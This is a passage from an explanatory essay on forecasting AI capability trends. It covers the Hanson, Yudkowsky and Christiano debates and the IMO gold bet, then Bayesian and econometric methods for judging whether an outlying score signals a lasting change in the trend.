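A defender of the trend can point out that chip designers already rely on ever faster computers. Each generation of chips is also harder to design, so the added computing power went into keeping the doubling time steady. This objection weakens the causal argument more when the change in causes is small than when it is millionfold. A more serious weakness is that Yudkowsky could not think of a historical case in which this kind of causal reasoning had contradicted a simple extrapolation and turned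 out to be right. He did mention the first self-copying molecule, which no extrapolation from the lifeless universe would have predicted, but he admitted that he probably would not have predicted it either.

Hanson was not very confident in his own extrapolation. He gave a 25% to 50% chance that the long-run growth pattern he relied on would not continue.

### Reference-class tennis

Any event belongs to many classes, and the classes can have very different track records. This is the reference-class problem. Yudkowsky complained in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010) that people were using the outside view to end arguments about AI when they had not agreed on a class. One blogger had grouped the idea of an AI-driven transformation with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had supposedly never come true. Hanson had grouped it with farming and industry, after which the whole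 economy grew faster. Yudkowsky would have grouped it with the origin of life and the rise of human design, both of which changed far more than economic growth.

Those classes predict, in order, that little will happen, that the world economy will accelerate, and that the old trends will be nearly useless. Whatever happens, someone can say afterwards that it resembled their class. Yudkowsky called this "reference class tennis" and preferred to state the underlying facts without the labels and ask how much they imply.

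Hanson thought it unfair to say he was trying to end the argument, since he had spent years on the details of Yudkowsky's case. He agreed that inside and outside views lie on a continuum. He cared most about the track record of the concepts a forecaster uses. Economists had tested their ideas about growth and innovation on many cases, and he saw no comparable record for "self-improving intelligence".

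The same problem arises with a single model. When o1 beat the trend, a forecaster could have grouped it with other record-setting models, most of which reflect ordinary progress, or with new training methods that improved results in several fields at once. The second class is much smaller, and lasting changes are probably more common in it. To choose a class, the forecaster has to examine o1 itself and decide which of its features matter.

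### Christiano and Yudkowsky on gradual progress

In late 2021 Yudkowsky had a similar argument with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who also took the risks seriously. Christiano expected AI performance to improve fairly continuously and predictably, at least where many people were already competing to improve it. He expected slightly worse AIs to be making a lot of money before anyone built one that could transform the world. Yudkowsky thought the decisive abilities could arrive before AI had much visible effect on the economy.

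Yudkowsky and Christiano clearly disagreed about whether the world economy would double within some four-year period before advanced AI either destroyed or remade everything. Yudkowsky thought this was much more likely if Christiano's view was right than if his own was, and Christiano was happy to bet that the growth would come first. But such a bet might not pay out for decades, and if Yudkowsky were right, there might be no one alive to collect the winnings.

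Past evidence was less help, because both views could explain it. Yudkowsky saw a leap in AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a world champion at Go in 2016. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was overestimating its size, and that fast progress was to be expected because few people had invested much in computer Go before DeepMind did. Chess had attracted far more work, and he doubted that neural networks would show up as a noticeable jump on a graph of chess playing strength over time. His theory therefore allowed for jumps in neglected fields. Yudkowsky's theory could also accommodate smooth curves, since a measure such as training loss can fall steadily while nobody knows what the next model will be able to do.

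One disagreement, about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), could be settled by 2025. The IMO is a yearly contest for school students, with six very hard problems. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold between 2022 and 2025, and a 4% chance that it would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky had said at least 16% for gold. They had also looked for an event that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he would be taking a similar risk, but found none that would be settled in time.

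In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental reasoning model had reached gold-medal level on the International Math Olympiad. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes OpenAI's Alexander Wei as saying that the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Wei also said that OpenAI had not used a narrow method built for the task. Google's model also reached gold. Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky's side had won.

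Yudkowsky had given an AI winning gold a probability of 16% and Christiano 8%, so the result favours Yudkowsky by a factor of two. An observer who had trusted them equally would now put about 67% of their trust in Yudkowsky and 33% in Christiano. If no AI had won gold, the result would have favoured Christiano by a factor of only 92/84, or about 1.1, and the observer would have put about 52% of their trust in him.

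Even a factor of two is probably too generous. Neither man had studied the question for long, so the bet partly compared two quick guesses about olympiad problems. Christiano also said in advance that the bet would hardly test trend extrapolation, because there was almost no trend to extrapolate. He added that few people had invested in automated theorem proving, which on his own theory made it a field where a jump could happen. The last step was also not very abrupt, because Google DeepMind had reached silver-medal standard in 2024, and Christiano had said that silver would not surprise him.

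He did think a gold medal should change his mind about other things. It might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and of a very fast takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. He planned a smaller change if an AI won gold in only some of the years without solving the hardest problems. That is roughly what happened in 2025, when both companies' models solved all but the last of the six problems.

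The odds matter as much as who won. Both men thought gold was unlikely. Soon after the bet, one trader on a public prediction market pushed its price for an AI gold down from 58% to 40%, apparently expecting an easy profit. Another commenter believed that most people in deep learning would have put the chance above 16%. The result is stronger evidence for widening forecast ranges in fields with little data than for an abrupt takeoff.

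### Expecting surprises that nobody can name

Christiano and Yudkowsky were arguing about particular abilities, but a forecaster can expect surprises without predicting any one of them. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, argued for this in the essay series *More Is Different for AI*, named after a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson, who argued that large changes in quantity can produce changes in kind. Uranium, for example, starts a chain reaction only when enough of it is packed together. Steinhardt (2022), in *Thought experiments provide a third anchor*, says that future AI systems should likewise often gain abilities that nobody designed, simply because developers made them bigger.

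Some made-up numbers show why this matters. Suppose there are 20 possible shifts, each with a 5% chance of happening in a given year, independently of the others. A forecaster who says "no" to every one will be right 95% of the time. But the chance that at least one happens is:

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

So in about two years out of three, something will happen that the forecaster considered unlikely. A forecaster can think, without contradiction, that each proposed breakthrough probably won't appear and that the overall trend will probably break somewhere.

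Steinhardt still considered trends useful. He treated current AI systems as a good starting point, but also looked at what humans can do that these systems can't yet, and used thought experiments about very capable optimisers. Each of the three corrects for things the others miss.

His argument gives a forecaster good reason to use wider ranges, but much less reason to believe that a particular anomaly is one of these shifts. Twenty possible shifts create many opportunities for false alarms, and Schaeffer and colleagues showed that some apparent jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. A forecaster also can't use the uranium analogy to estimate whether AI should have one shift a decade or five a year, and many things just get bigger when more is added.

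### Which trend to extend

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, thought that much of this argument arose because people used "outside view" to mean different things. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, listed methods he had heard called by that name. Besides using reference classes, they included extending a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several methods, correcting for a suspected bias, and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. Experiments in Kahneman's tradition support using reference classes, but people were treating those results as support for other methods that nobody had tested in the same way. He recommended that forecasters drop the term and name the method they are using.

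Some readers thought this went too far. One reviewer found the distinction very useful and wanted people to ask speakers what they meant by it. Another saw a real difference between looking for patterns and looking for mechanisms, but cautioned against assuming that patterns were more scientific. Kokotajlo agreed that the milder advice was sensible but stood by his own. His advice is practical for a forecaster facing an anomaly, because "the outside view says it's a fluke" might refer to a count of past flukes or just to a feeling that the result is weird.

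Kokotajlo lists trend extrapolation as both an outside view and an inside view. People call it an outside view when they simply extend a line, and an inside view when they argue for extending that line rather than another. In both cases someone has to choose the line, even if they don't mention it.

Hanson's growth data are a good example. Yudkowsky quotes the figures, to which the last column adds the speed-up at each step:

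| What was growing | Began | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 550 million BC | 34 million years | |
| Human hunters | 2 million BC | 230,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farmers | 4700 BC | 860 years | about 270 times |
| Industrial economy | 1730 | 58 years at first, now about 15 | about 57 times, using 15 years |

One forecaster extends the bottom row: the economy keeps doubling every 15 years, growing a little under 5% a year, and is four times as large in 30 years. Another extends the trend in the doubling times themselves. If the next mode is between 57 and 270 times faster than the present one, the economy will double every 3 to 14 weeks. Hanson himself estimated a doubling time of a week to a month, after a transition lasting a few years at most. At one doubling a month, the economy would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. He thought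 that within a century the world would be substantially overdue for such a transition.

Both forecasters are extrapolating, but the second uses a longer record. The first will treat a year of 20% growth as an anomaly, while the second may see it as the start of an overdue transition. More data on the industrial economy would make the first forecast more precise without showing whether a new growth mode was coming. The second forecast is based on only three speed-ups, which involve quantities as different as brain size and economic output. Choosing between the forecasts requires a causal judgment about whether AI will do to industry what industry did to farming.

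After o1, forecasters had to make the same kind of judgement about causes. They could extrapolate from the whole capability record since 2023 or give most weight to the few reasoning models.

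## How does Bayesian reasoning treat an observation far from the trend?

Bayesian reasoning turns that judgement into arithmetic. A forecaster states how plausible each explanation was without the new observation, and how probable the observation would be if each explanation were true. Bayes' rule then gives the new probabilities. For two rival hypotheses $A$ and $B$ and an observation $D$, the odds form of the rule is:

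$$\frac{P(A\mid D)}{P(B\mid D)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(D\mid A)}{P(D\mid B)}$$

The left side is the posterior odds, the odds on $A$ against $B$ after taking $D$ into account. These equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable $D$ is under $A$ than under $B$.

The physicist E. T. Jaynes, in *Elementary Hypothesis Testing* (1995), works through an example of a factory with eleven machines. In ten of them, one widget in six is defective, and in the eleventh, one in three is. An inspector picks a box without knowing which machine filled it, so the prior odds that it came from the eleventh machine are 1 to 10. A defective widget is twice as probable from that machine, so each one the inspector finds doubles the odds, while each sound widget multiplies them by 0.8. Four defective widgets in a row bring the odds to 16 to 10, or a probability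 of about 62%.

If both hypotheses predict an observation equally well, the odds stay where they were, however surprising the observation is.

### Why normal curves always compromise

Suppose a trend forecasts that a new model's true score will be 10, with a standard deviation of 1. Testers then measure it at 16, also with a standard deviation of 1. If both uncertainties follow normal curves, Bayes' rule gives an average weighted by precision:

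$$\text{estimate} = \frac{10/1^2 + 16/1^2}{1/1^2 + 1/1^2} = 13$$

Under the forecast, the probability of a score of 13 or more was about 1 in 740. Going by the measurement alone, a true score of 13 or less is just as improbable. Yet the best estimate becomes 13, with a standard deviation of 0.71. The standard deviation would be the same if the measurement had been 10, matching the forecast, so the conflict doesn't make the forecaster any less confident. Changing the standard deviation of the forecast or the measurement only moves the compromise between them. If the forecast's were 0.5, for example, the estimate would be 11.2.

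This happens because a normal curve falls quickly away from its centre. A true score of 13 requires both sources to be wrong by 3 standard deviations, and the product of the two curves' heights there is about 1/8,100 of its maximum. A true score of 10 or 16 requires only one source to be wrong, but by 6 standard deviations, where the curve has fallen to about 1/66,000,000 of its peak. With normal curves, two moderate errors are always more probable than one large error spanning the same gap.

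### Heavy tails

In practice, one big error is often a better explanation than two moderate ones. A heavy-tailed distribution allows for this because it gives extreme values much more weight than the normal curve does. A standard example is the Cauchy curve, whose height at a distance $z$ from the centre is proportional to $1/(1+z^2)$. At a distance of 6, its height is still 1/37 of its peak. Two errors of 3 give 1/10 times 1/10, or 1/100, so the single big error is more plausible.

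Giving one source or both a Cauchy curve of width 1 changes the answer completely:

| Forecast's curve | Measurement's curve | Estimate of the true score |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 13 |
| Normal | Cauchy | about 10.4 |
| Cauchy | Normal | about 15.6 |
| Cauchy | Cauchy | two equal peaks, near 10.2 and 15.8 |

When a measurement conflicts with the forecast, the forecaster mostly discounts whichever has the heavier-tailed distribution, and the discount grows with the conflict. If both curves are normal, a measurement of 22 would raise the estimate to 16, but with a Cauchy curve for the measurement the estimate would fall back to about 10.2.

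Bruno de Finetti argued in 1961 that a Bayesian needs no separate rule for discarding outliers, because the assumed distribution of errors already determines how much each observation counts. In 1973 Philip Dawid gave conditions under which a single observation loses all influence as it moves further away. Anthony O'Hagan showed in 1979 that an outlier never loses its influence if errors are normal, but does with some heavy-tailed errors, once there are enough other observations to show that it is an outlier. O'Hagan and Pericchi reviewed fifty years of such results in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution* (2012). They consider a compromise between two conflicting sources unrealistic when it contradicts both.

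They also warn that the proofs don't extend to the complicated models people use in practice. Most of the proofs describe what happens as the conflict becomes extreme, but a real anomaly may be only moderately far from the trend. Later work has partly filled this gap for straight-line fits, the case closest to a capability trend. *Bayesian Robustness to Outliers in Linear Regression and Ratio Estimation* (2016) uses "super heavy-tailed" errors to protect every part of the fit from outliers, and *Simple proof of robustness for Bayesian heavy-tailed linear regression models* (2025) covers a broad class of heavy-tailed errors.

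Choosing the tails is harder. Fúquene, Cook and Pericchi, writing about clinical trials, observe that people may know a lot about where to centre a prior and how wide to make it, but very little about its tails. Yet when the prior and the data conflict, the tails largely determine the result. A forecaster with the residuals of 30 past models can estimate their ordinary scatter fairly well, but almost certainly can't learn from them how often a residual of four standard deviations occurs.

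For AI, a heavy tail on the forecast allows for a broken trend, while a heavy tail on the measurement allows for a bad test. *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression* (2021) assumes that the data can be trusted and puts the heavy tails on the prior. It aims to keep results close to those of an ordinary prior when the prior and the data don't conflict. Trusting the data would be optimistic for the newest score on a capability index, which is usually the least certain.

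### Good and bad observations

George Box and George Tiao proposed a more explicit treatment in 1968. They assumed that most observations are good, with the usual scatter $\sigma$, and that a small share $\beta$ are bad, with a scatter $\tau$ times as wide. The probability density of a residual $r$ is then a mixture of two normal curves:

$$p(r) = (1-\beta)\,N(r;\,0,\,\sigma) + \beta\,N(r;\,0,\,\tau\sigma)$$

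$N(r; m, s)$ is the height at $r$ of a normal curve with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. Bayes' rule gives the probability that each observation is bad, and the fit gives doubtful observations less weight without deleting them.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Outlier-Robust Bayesian Profile Fitting for Magnetically Confined Plasmas*, use this mixture at KSTAR, a fusion device in South Korea. Stray laser light and similar glitches corrupt some readings there, and the thousands of profiles are too many to check by hand. They assume that 0.3% of readings are bad and that bad readings scatter 20 times as widely as good ones. With these settings, a reading becomes more likely bad than good at about 4.2 standard deviations. The probability that it is bad rises sharply, from about 1% at three standard deviations to 31% at four and 97% at five.

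A trend estimate can be badly wrong if the model doesn't allow for bad points. In *Dealing with Duff Data*, Sivia fitted straight lines to simulated data that contained rogue signals. The true gradient was 10. Ordinary least squares, which assumes normal errors, put it at −1.5 with an error bar of 0.8, so even the direction was wrong. A mixture model, which treats each point as either good or bad, gave 9.7 with an error bar of 0.9. According to *Data analysis recipes* (2010), most of the benefit comes from modelling the bad points at all, so the mixture doesn't need to describe them well.

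Press (1996), in *Understanding Data Better with Bayesian and Global Statistical Methods*, applied a similar mixture to 13 conflicting measurements of the Hubble constant, the rate at which the universe expands. Most had about a 75% chance of being right, and the chance that all 13 were wrong was 0.3%. In an ordinary weighted average, one measurement with an unrealistically small error bar can shift the result almost anywhere. The mixture limits this, because shrinking the error bar beyond a certain point makes the measurement less credible and reduces its weight. But Press acknowledges that a mistake repeated often enough will still dominate the result, because the method assumes that errors are independent. Similarly, if several benchmarks share a flaw, their results could be mistaken for independent evidence that a model is strong.

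The mixture has a more basic limitation for trend forecasting because it can treat a discordant point only as bad data. Sivia first says that an unexpected reading may reflect a real physical phenomenon, in which case the straight-line model needs revising, but then deals only with faulty readings. A forecaster who wants to notice a regime change needs more categories than good and bad data.

### One model, four explanations

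This example applies the four explanations from earlier to made-up numbers. A capability index normally scatters around its trend by 1.5 points. A new model scores 6 points above the trend, and any change in the trend would have happened two months ago.

The forecaster gives ordinary scatter a prior of 88%, and it should produce residuals centred on zero. A measurement fault gets 4%, and its residuals are also centred on zero but have a standard deviation of 6, since an error can be large and go either way. A lasting jump gets 5% and should put the model about 5 points above the trend. A faster slope gets 3% and should put it only about 2.5 points above, because the extra growth has had just two months to build up.

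| Explanation | Prior | Predicted residual (mean, standard deviation) | Density at 6 | Prior × density | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scatter | 88% | 0, 1.5 | 0.00009 | 0.00008 | 1% |
| Measurement fault | 4% | 0, 6 | 0.040 | 0.0016 | 16% |
| Lasting jump | 5% | 5, 3 | 0.126 | 0.0063 | 64% |
| Faster slope | 3% | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.060 | 0.0018 | 18% |

The density column shows the height of each explanation's normal curve at a residual of 6. Multiplying each density by its explanation's prior gives the next column, which sums to about 0.0098. Dividing each product by that total gives the posteriors.

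One model's result has lowered the probability of ordinary scatter from 88% to 1%. A lasting jump is now the most likely explanation, at 64%, but there is still more than one chance in three that something else happened. The three remaining explanations lead to very different forecasts, and averaging them would repeat the mistake made with the 13. It is better to keep the forecasts separate until a second observation helps to tell the explanations apart.

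The good-and-bad mixture would have failed here because it includes only scatter and fault. With their priors kept in the same ratio, the forecaster would be 95% sure that the measurement was faulty. Including the other two explanations lowers that probability to 16%.

The size of the residual also matters, in a less obvious way:

| Residual | Ordinary scatter | Measurement fault | Lasting jump | Faster slope |
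|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 72% | 5% | 12% | 11% |
| 4.5 points | 18% | 14% | 45% | 24% |
| 6 points | 1% | 16% | 64% | 18% |
| 12 points | under 1% | 45% | 55% | under 1% |
| 15 points | under 1% | 82% | 18% | under 1% |

A bigger surprise is better evidence that AI has changed, but only up to a point. Beyond that, it is better evidence of a mistake, because the forecaster expected real jumps to be around 5 points but thought mistakes could be almost any size. A forecaster who considered 15-point jumps realistic would get a different bottom row.

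A p-value isn't the probability that the trend still holds. A residual 2.5 standard deviations above the line has a one-sided p-value of 0.006, the figure Kwa and colleagues reported for o3. Under the same priors, a residual of that size (3.75 points in this example) would leave about a 45% probability that the observation is ordinary scatter.

### How much depends on the priors

Here are the posteriors for the same 6-point residual under other priors. Each cell gives the prior and then the posterior.

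| Forecaster | Scatter | Fault | Jump | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88% → 1% | 4% → 16% | 5% → 64% | 3% → 18% |
| Thinks all three alternatives are rare | 97% → 4% | 1% → 17% | 1% → 54% | 1% → 26% |
| Distrusts the index | 72% → under 1% | 20% → 50% | 5% → 39% | 3% → 11% |
| Expects speed-ups more than jumps | 84% → 1% | 4% → 16% | 2% → 25% | 10% → 59% |

All four forecasters reject ordinary scatter as the explanation, but they disagree about what happened. A forecaster would have needed a prior of roughly 99.9% for scatter to still give it about even odds after the observation. The densities of the other three explanations at 6 points differ by a factor of about three at most, so the choice among them closely follows the priors.

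The predicted residuals are also the forecaster's judgements. A faster slope that adds 2.5 points in two months adds 15 points a year, which is a very large speed-up. The earlier example, in which growth rises from 6 to 14 points a year, would give only about 1.3 extra points in two months. If the forecaster predicts a residual of 1.3 with a standard deviation of 2, the posterior probability of a faster slope falls from 18% to about 5%, and that of a lasting jump rises to 75%. A modest speed-up is therefore hard to detect early on, and a large residual is weak evidence for one.

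The 1% posterior probability of scatter depends on ordinary residuals following a normal distribution. Suppose they instead follow a Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, a common heavy-tailed curve, with the same standard deviation of 1.5. The density at 6 points is then about 16 times as high, and the posterior probability of scatter rises to 12%. A forecaster would need far more past models than anyone has to rule that distribution out. The data in this example therefore support calling scatter unlikely, but not setting its probability as low as 1%.

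### Priors chosen after the surprise

Before a trend seems to break, forecasters rarely write down the probability that it will. Someone who sets this prior afterwards can choose whichever value gives the answer they want.

Jaynes points out that "prior" refers to a place in the reasoning rather than a time. If a scientist collects data and then, before analysing it, learns something surprising that changes how the analysis should go, that information is still prior because it isn't part of the data. Similarly, a forecaster may set priors after a model's release, as long as they rest on something other than the model's score, such as how often past scores turned out to be wrong.

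But forecasters find it hard to ignore a score they have already seen. If they let it raise their prior for a jump and then apply Bayes' rule, they count the same evidence twice. In the example, using the posteriors as priors and updating on the 6-point residual again would raise the probability of a lasting jump from 64% to 82% without any new evidence.

The simplest protection is to record the priors before the next major release. If it is too late for that, forecasters can publish the result under several priors, as in the table above, and see which conclusions hold under all of them. They can also use a trick that Jaynes, in *Queer uses for probability theory* (2003), credits to the statistician I. J. Good. They imagine how much evidence would leave them thoroughly unsure of a hypothesis, rather than asking directly how strongly they believe it. Under the example's original priors, ordinary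 scatter reaches even odds at a residual of about 3.6 points. A forecaster who would have dismissed a residual of that size as scatter has set the prior for scatter too low.

### Explanations nobody listed

The posteriors in the example add up to 100% because the calculation assumes that one of the four explanations is true. Leaving out an explanation is the same as giving it a prior of zero, which no evidence can raise.

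Jaynes shows how much alternative explanations can matter in *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*. In a published card-guessing experiment, Gloria Stewart was right 9,410 times in 37,100 attempts. Random guessing would give an average of 7,420 correct answers with a standard deviation of 77, so her score was almost 26 standard deviations too high. If chance and telepathy were the only possible explanations, the probability of telepathy given this score would have more than a hundred nines after the decimal point. But the researchers might have made recording errors, missed a hidden mirror, left out her bad days or invented the results. Any of these could have produced the reported score as easily as telepathy, and Jaynes thought each was more probable than telepathy before seeing the score.

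Jaynes put his own prior odds for telepathy at about 1 in 10 billion. If someone with that prior gave all forms of error and deception combined a chance of 1 in 1,000, they would conclude that error or deception was ten million times as probable as telepathy. A higher score wouldn't change that ratio, because it would only strengthen the case against chance. Jaynes notes that later evidence also pointed to deception.

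Nobody can list every possibility in advance. Box (1979), in *Robustness in the Strategy of Scientific Model Building*, considered the attempt hopeless because a model can always be wrong in one more way. He advised starting with a simple model that allows for the most likely problems, then examining the residuals for signs of something it missed. *The anti-Bayesian moment and its passing* (2012) likewise treats checking and expanding the model as central to Bayesian analysis.

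One such check is to calculate how probable the observation was under the list as a whole. Before seeing the new model, the forecaster in the example gave a residual of 6 points or more about a 2.7% chance, and a residual of 15 or more about a 1 in 3,700 chance. The first is unusual but no reason to distrust the list. If the residual were 15, the 82% probability of a measurement fault would mean only that a fault was the least bad of four poor explanations, and the forecaster should look for a fifth.

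Another option is to add "something else" to the list, with a small prior and a very broad prediction. If its prior is 2%, taken from ordinary scatter, and its prediction is spread evenly from −20 to +20 points, its posterior probability is about 5% after a residual of 6 and 78% after a residual of 15. This is a useful warning, but the exact figures depend on an arbitrary range, and "something else" is too vague to help forecast the next model.

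### Extraordinary claims

People often respond to a surprising result with the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The idea is much older than that wording. Jaynes cites Laplace, who wrote in the early nineteenth century that it would take an immense weight of testimony to establish a suspension of the laws of nature. The odds form makes the requirement exact:

$$\text{likelihood ratio needed} = \frac{\text{posterior odds wanted}}{\text{prior odds}}$$

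In Bayesian terms, an extraordinary claim has low prior odds and extraordinary evidence has a high likelihood ratio. If a lasting jump has a prior probability of 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, it takes a likelihood ratio of 19 to bring the odds to even and 361 to bring the probability to 95%. A claim with prior odds of 1 to 1 million would need a ratio of 19 million to reach 95%.

The likelihood ratio must compare the claim with all its rivals, weighted by their priors. The 6-point residual is 1,410 times as probable under a lasting jump as under ordinary scatter, but only about 3 times as probable as under a measurement fault and 2 times as probable as under a faster slope. Against all three together, the ratio is about 34. That makes a lasting jump more likely than not, but it is less than a tenth of the ratio needed for a 95% probability. Whether a company should wait for 95% before acting depends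 on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

The maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence doesn't automatically favour the trend. Under the normal curve, ordinary scatter produces a residual of four standard deviations or more above the line only about once in 32,000 tries, so attributing such a residual to scatter is also an extraordinary claim. A change of trend in AI is also much less extraordinary than a suspension of natural law, since reasoning models brought one within the past few years. And scepticism can go too far. In Laplace's youth, educated people dismissed reports of stones falling from the sky as folklore, until a fall at L'Aigle in 1803 left fragments that scientists could examine.

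Someone with a true but extraordinary result can make it more believable by ruling out error. Jaynes and his colleague G. L. Bretthorst found a way to estimate the frequencies in a signal with a resolution orders of magnitude better than the usual method's. Jaynes thought people would have believed a 50% improvement immediately. They doubted the much larger one until he and Bretthorst published many worked analyses and gave away their programs, so that doubters could try the method on their own data.

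## How can a one-off outlier be told from a lasting change?

Telling a one-off outlier from a lasting change usually means waiting for the next comparable model. In the index example, a model 6 points above the trend left ordinary scatter with a probability of 1%, but did little to separate a lasting jump (64%), a faster slope (18%) and a measurement fault (16%). The results expected under these three explanations differ much more for a second model six months later.

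Under ordinary scatter, the second model should land near the old line, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The same is true if testers made a mistake that affected only the first model. A lasting jump predicts a residual of about 6, with a standard deviation of 2. A faster slope that adds 15 points a year has now had eight months to build up, so it predicts a residual of 10, with a standard deviation of 2.5. The forecaster uses the first-stage posteriors as the new priors and applies Bayes' rule again:

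| Second residual | Ordinary scatter | Measurement fault | Lasting jump | Faster slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 point | 4% | 83% | 13% | under 1% |
| +6 points | under 1% | under 1% | 94% | 6% |
| +8 points | under 1% | under 1% | 79% | 21% |
| +10 points | under 1% | under 1% | 37% | 63% |

A second residual of +10 raises the probability of a faster slope from 18% to about 63%, and one of +6 lowers it to about 6%. A residual of +8 rules out a one-off fault but barely helps to distinguish between the two lasting changes, because it is about equally likely under both. After a residual of +1, the forecaster should conclude that the first score was probably wrong, even though nobody has re-tested the first model.

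Even at +10, there is more than a one in three chance that the level only jumped. A third model after another six months would probably settle the question, because the two predictions would then be 6 and 17.5.

Waiting doesn't help with every kind of fault. If a flaw in the index inflates both scores by the same amount, the second residual should be about 6, just as it would be after a lasting jump. After a result of +6, the probability of such a flaw would still be about 19%. To rule it out, the forecaster needs to use a different test rather than score another model on the same index.

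### Reading a run of forecast errors

Economists have the same problem with inflation and output, but they get new data every month. The Oxford econometrician David Hendry has spent decades studying how to forecast after location shifts, or sudden changes in the average level of a series. In *A Novel Approach to Forecasting After Large Forecast Errors*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026) identify the type of change from successive forecast errors. These errors vanish after an outlier, stay about the same size after a step change in level, and keep growing after a change in slope.

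When the forecast for a month misses badly, the forecaster adds a variable to the model that equals 1 in that month and 0 in every other. This variable absorbs the whole error, so the unusual month doesn't change the fitted trend, and the next forecast still follows that trend. If that forecast also misses badly in the same direction, the forecaster adds another such variable. They then try replacing both with a single lasting shift in level or a single change in trend, and keep whichever makes the monthly corrections unnecessary.

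In simulations with 80 observations before the break, the method detected a change in growth of at least four times the usual noise from the first observation after the break more than 90% of the time. A change of twice the noise took two observations to detect. By the fourth or fifth observation, the method detected breaks of almost any size.

Castle and colleagues then applied the method to British consumer prices, using data from 2010 to 2024. Annual inflation rose from mid-2021 to over 9% in late 2022, and the Bank of England's forecasts were badly wrong. The method detected three upward breaks, each after two bad monthly forecasts in a row. After the third pair, in April and May 2022, it forecast prices 16 months ahead and predicted the first eight falls in inflation after the peak. This success was partly arithmetic, because annual inflation tends to fall once the steepest price rises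 drop out of the comparison.

They made these forecasts in hindsight, but used only the data available at each date. They also estimated a fourth break, in October 2023, from a single error. This worked, but they normally want a second error before correcting for a new trend, because if the first was an outlier, the correction can make forecasts worse.

Practical forecasters had been adjusting their models by recent errors since at least the 1970s, and some economists derided the habit as "con adjustments". Hendry was once a critic too, and at a US Federal Reserve meeting he asked a forecaster why he needed adjustments if his model was good. Hendry and Michael Clements later worked out why the adjustments help. After a location shift, a model keeps missing in the same direction, so its last error is a useful guide to its next one.

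### One line or two

A forecaster who has the whole record can ask whether two straight lines describe it better than one. The economist Gregory Chow published the standard test in 1960. It fits one line to all the data, then separate lines before and after a chosen date, and compares the leftover errors:

$$F = \frac{(S_1 - S_2)/k}{S_2/(n-2k)}$$

$S_1$ is the sum of squared residuals around the single line, and $S_2$ is the sum around the two lines together. $n$ is the number of observations, and $k$ is the number of constants in each line, which is 2 for a level and a slope. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test checks whether the improvement is larger than scatter alone would produce. With 24 models, $S_1 = 60$ and $S_2 = 40$, $F$ is 5. If the trend never changed and the errors are normal and independent, $F$ would be 5 or higher about 1.7% of the time.

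That figure holds only if the forecaster chose the date without looking at the data. Someone who picks the date where the chart seems to bend has, in effect, tried many dates and kept the one with the clearest apparent change. With ten independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm would be $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the actual chance is lower, but it is still well above 5%.

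Choosing a famous event instead doesn't necessarily solve this. The econometrician Bruce Hansen (1992) gives the example of the 1974 oil shock. Researchers picked 1974 because they already knew growth had slowed then, so an ordinary Chow test at that date proves very little. A test for a break at o1's release has the same weakness if the forecaster chose o1 because its score was surprising. Slope ratios, including the one Anthropic calculated for Mythos Preview, also depend on the date chosen.

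Richard Quandt's 1960 remedy was to run the test at every possible date and take the largest result. The largest of many results needs a higher threshold than a single result does, and statisticians only worked out how high around 1990. *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* (Boldea and Hall, 2025) recommends finding the threshold by simulation. The forecaster fits a single line to the data, multiplies each residual by a random number (such as +1 or −1), and adds the results back to the line. This produces an artificial history without a break, and the forecaster records the largest $F$ in it. Repeating the process several hundred times shows how large that value gets by chance.

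Tests for a structural break work less well on the newest data. The segments before and after the break must usually each contain at least 15% of the observations, so with 24 models the test can't place a break within the last three. *Consistent Testing for Structural Change at the Ends of the Sample* (McCracken, 2012) argues that Chow tests can work even at the ends of the sample, but it covers only changes in level, not in slope.

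The old trend line can give better forecasts even when a forecaster is right that the trend has changed. Suppose the old line is now 3 points too low on average, with a standard deviation of 1, while a new line fitted to three models is right on average but has a standard deviation of 4. The typical error is about 3.2 points with the old line and 4 with the new one. The new line becomes the better choice only as data from more models reduce its standard deviation.

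### Tracking the time since the last change

The Chow test gives a verdict on a finished record. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, developed a method that updates with each observation. It keeps a probability for every possible "run length", the number of observations since the last change. When new data arrives, it goes through these steps:

1. For each run length, calculate how probable the new observation was, using only the data from that run.
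2. Multiply by the chance that no change occurred, and make the run one observation longer.
3. Add up the probability that a change occurred, over all the old run lengths, and assign it to a run length of zero.
4. Rescale everything to add up to 100%, then update each run's estimates.

The user has to supply the hazard rate, which is the chance of a change at each step. Adams and MacKay set it at 1 in 250 for rock measurements made inside a well.

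In a small version of this calculation, suppose each new model has a 5% chance of starting a new regime, and scores scatter by 1.5 points. A new regime's level can be above or below the old one, with a standard deviation of 6 points, and the regime begins with the first model whose score reflects it. The first surprising model is again 6 points above the line.

| Most recent change | After the first model (+6) | If the second is also +6 | If the second is 0 |
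|---|---|---|---|
| No change yet | 4% | under 1% | 57% |
| At the first model | 96% | 99% | 25% |
| At the second model | | 1% | 18% |

After one observation, the method assigned a 96% probability to a change because it had no category for bad data. If the second model's result is back on the trend line, most of that probability disappears, but some goes to the odd explanation that the regime changed twice.

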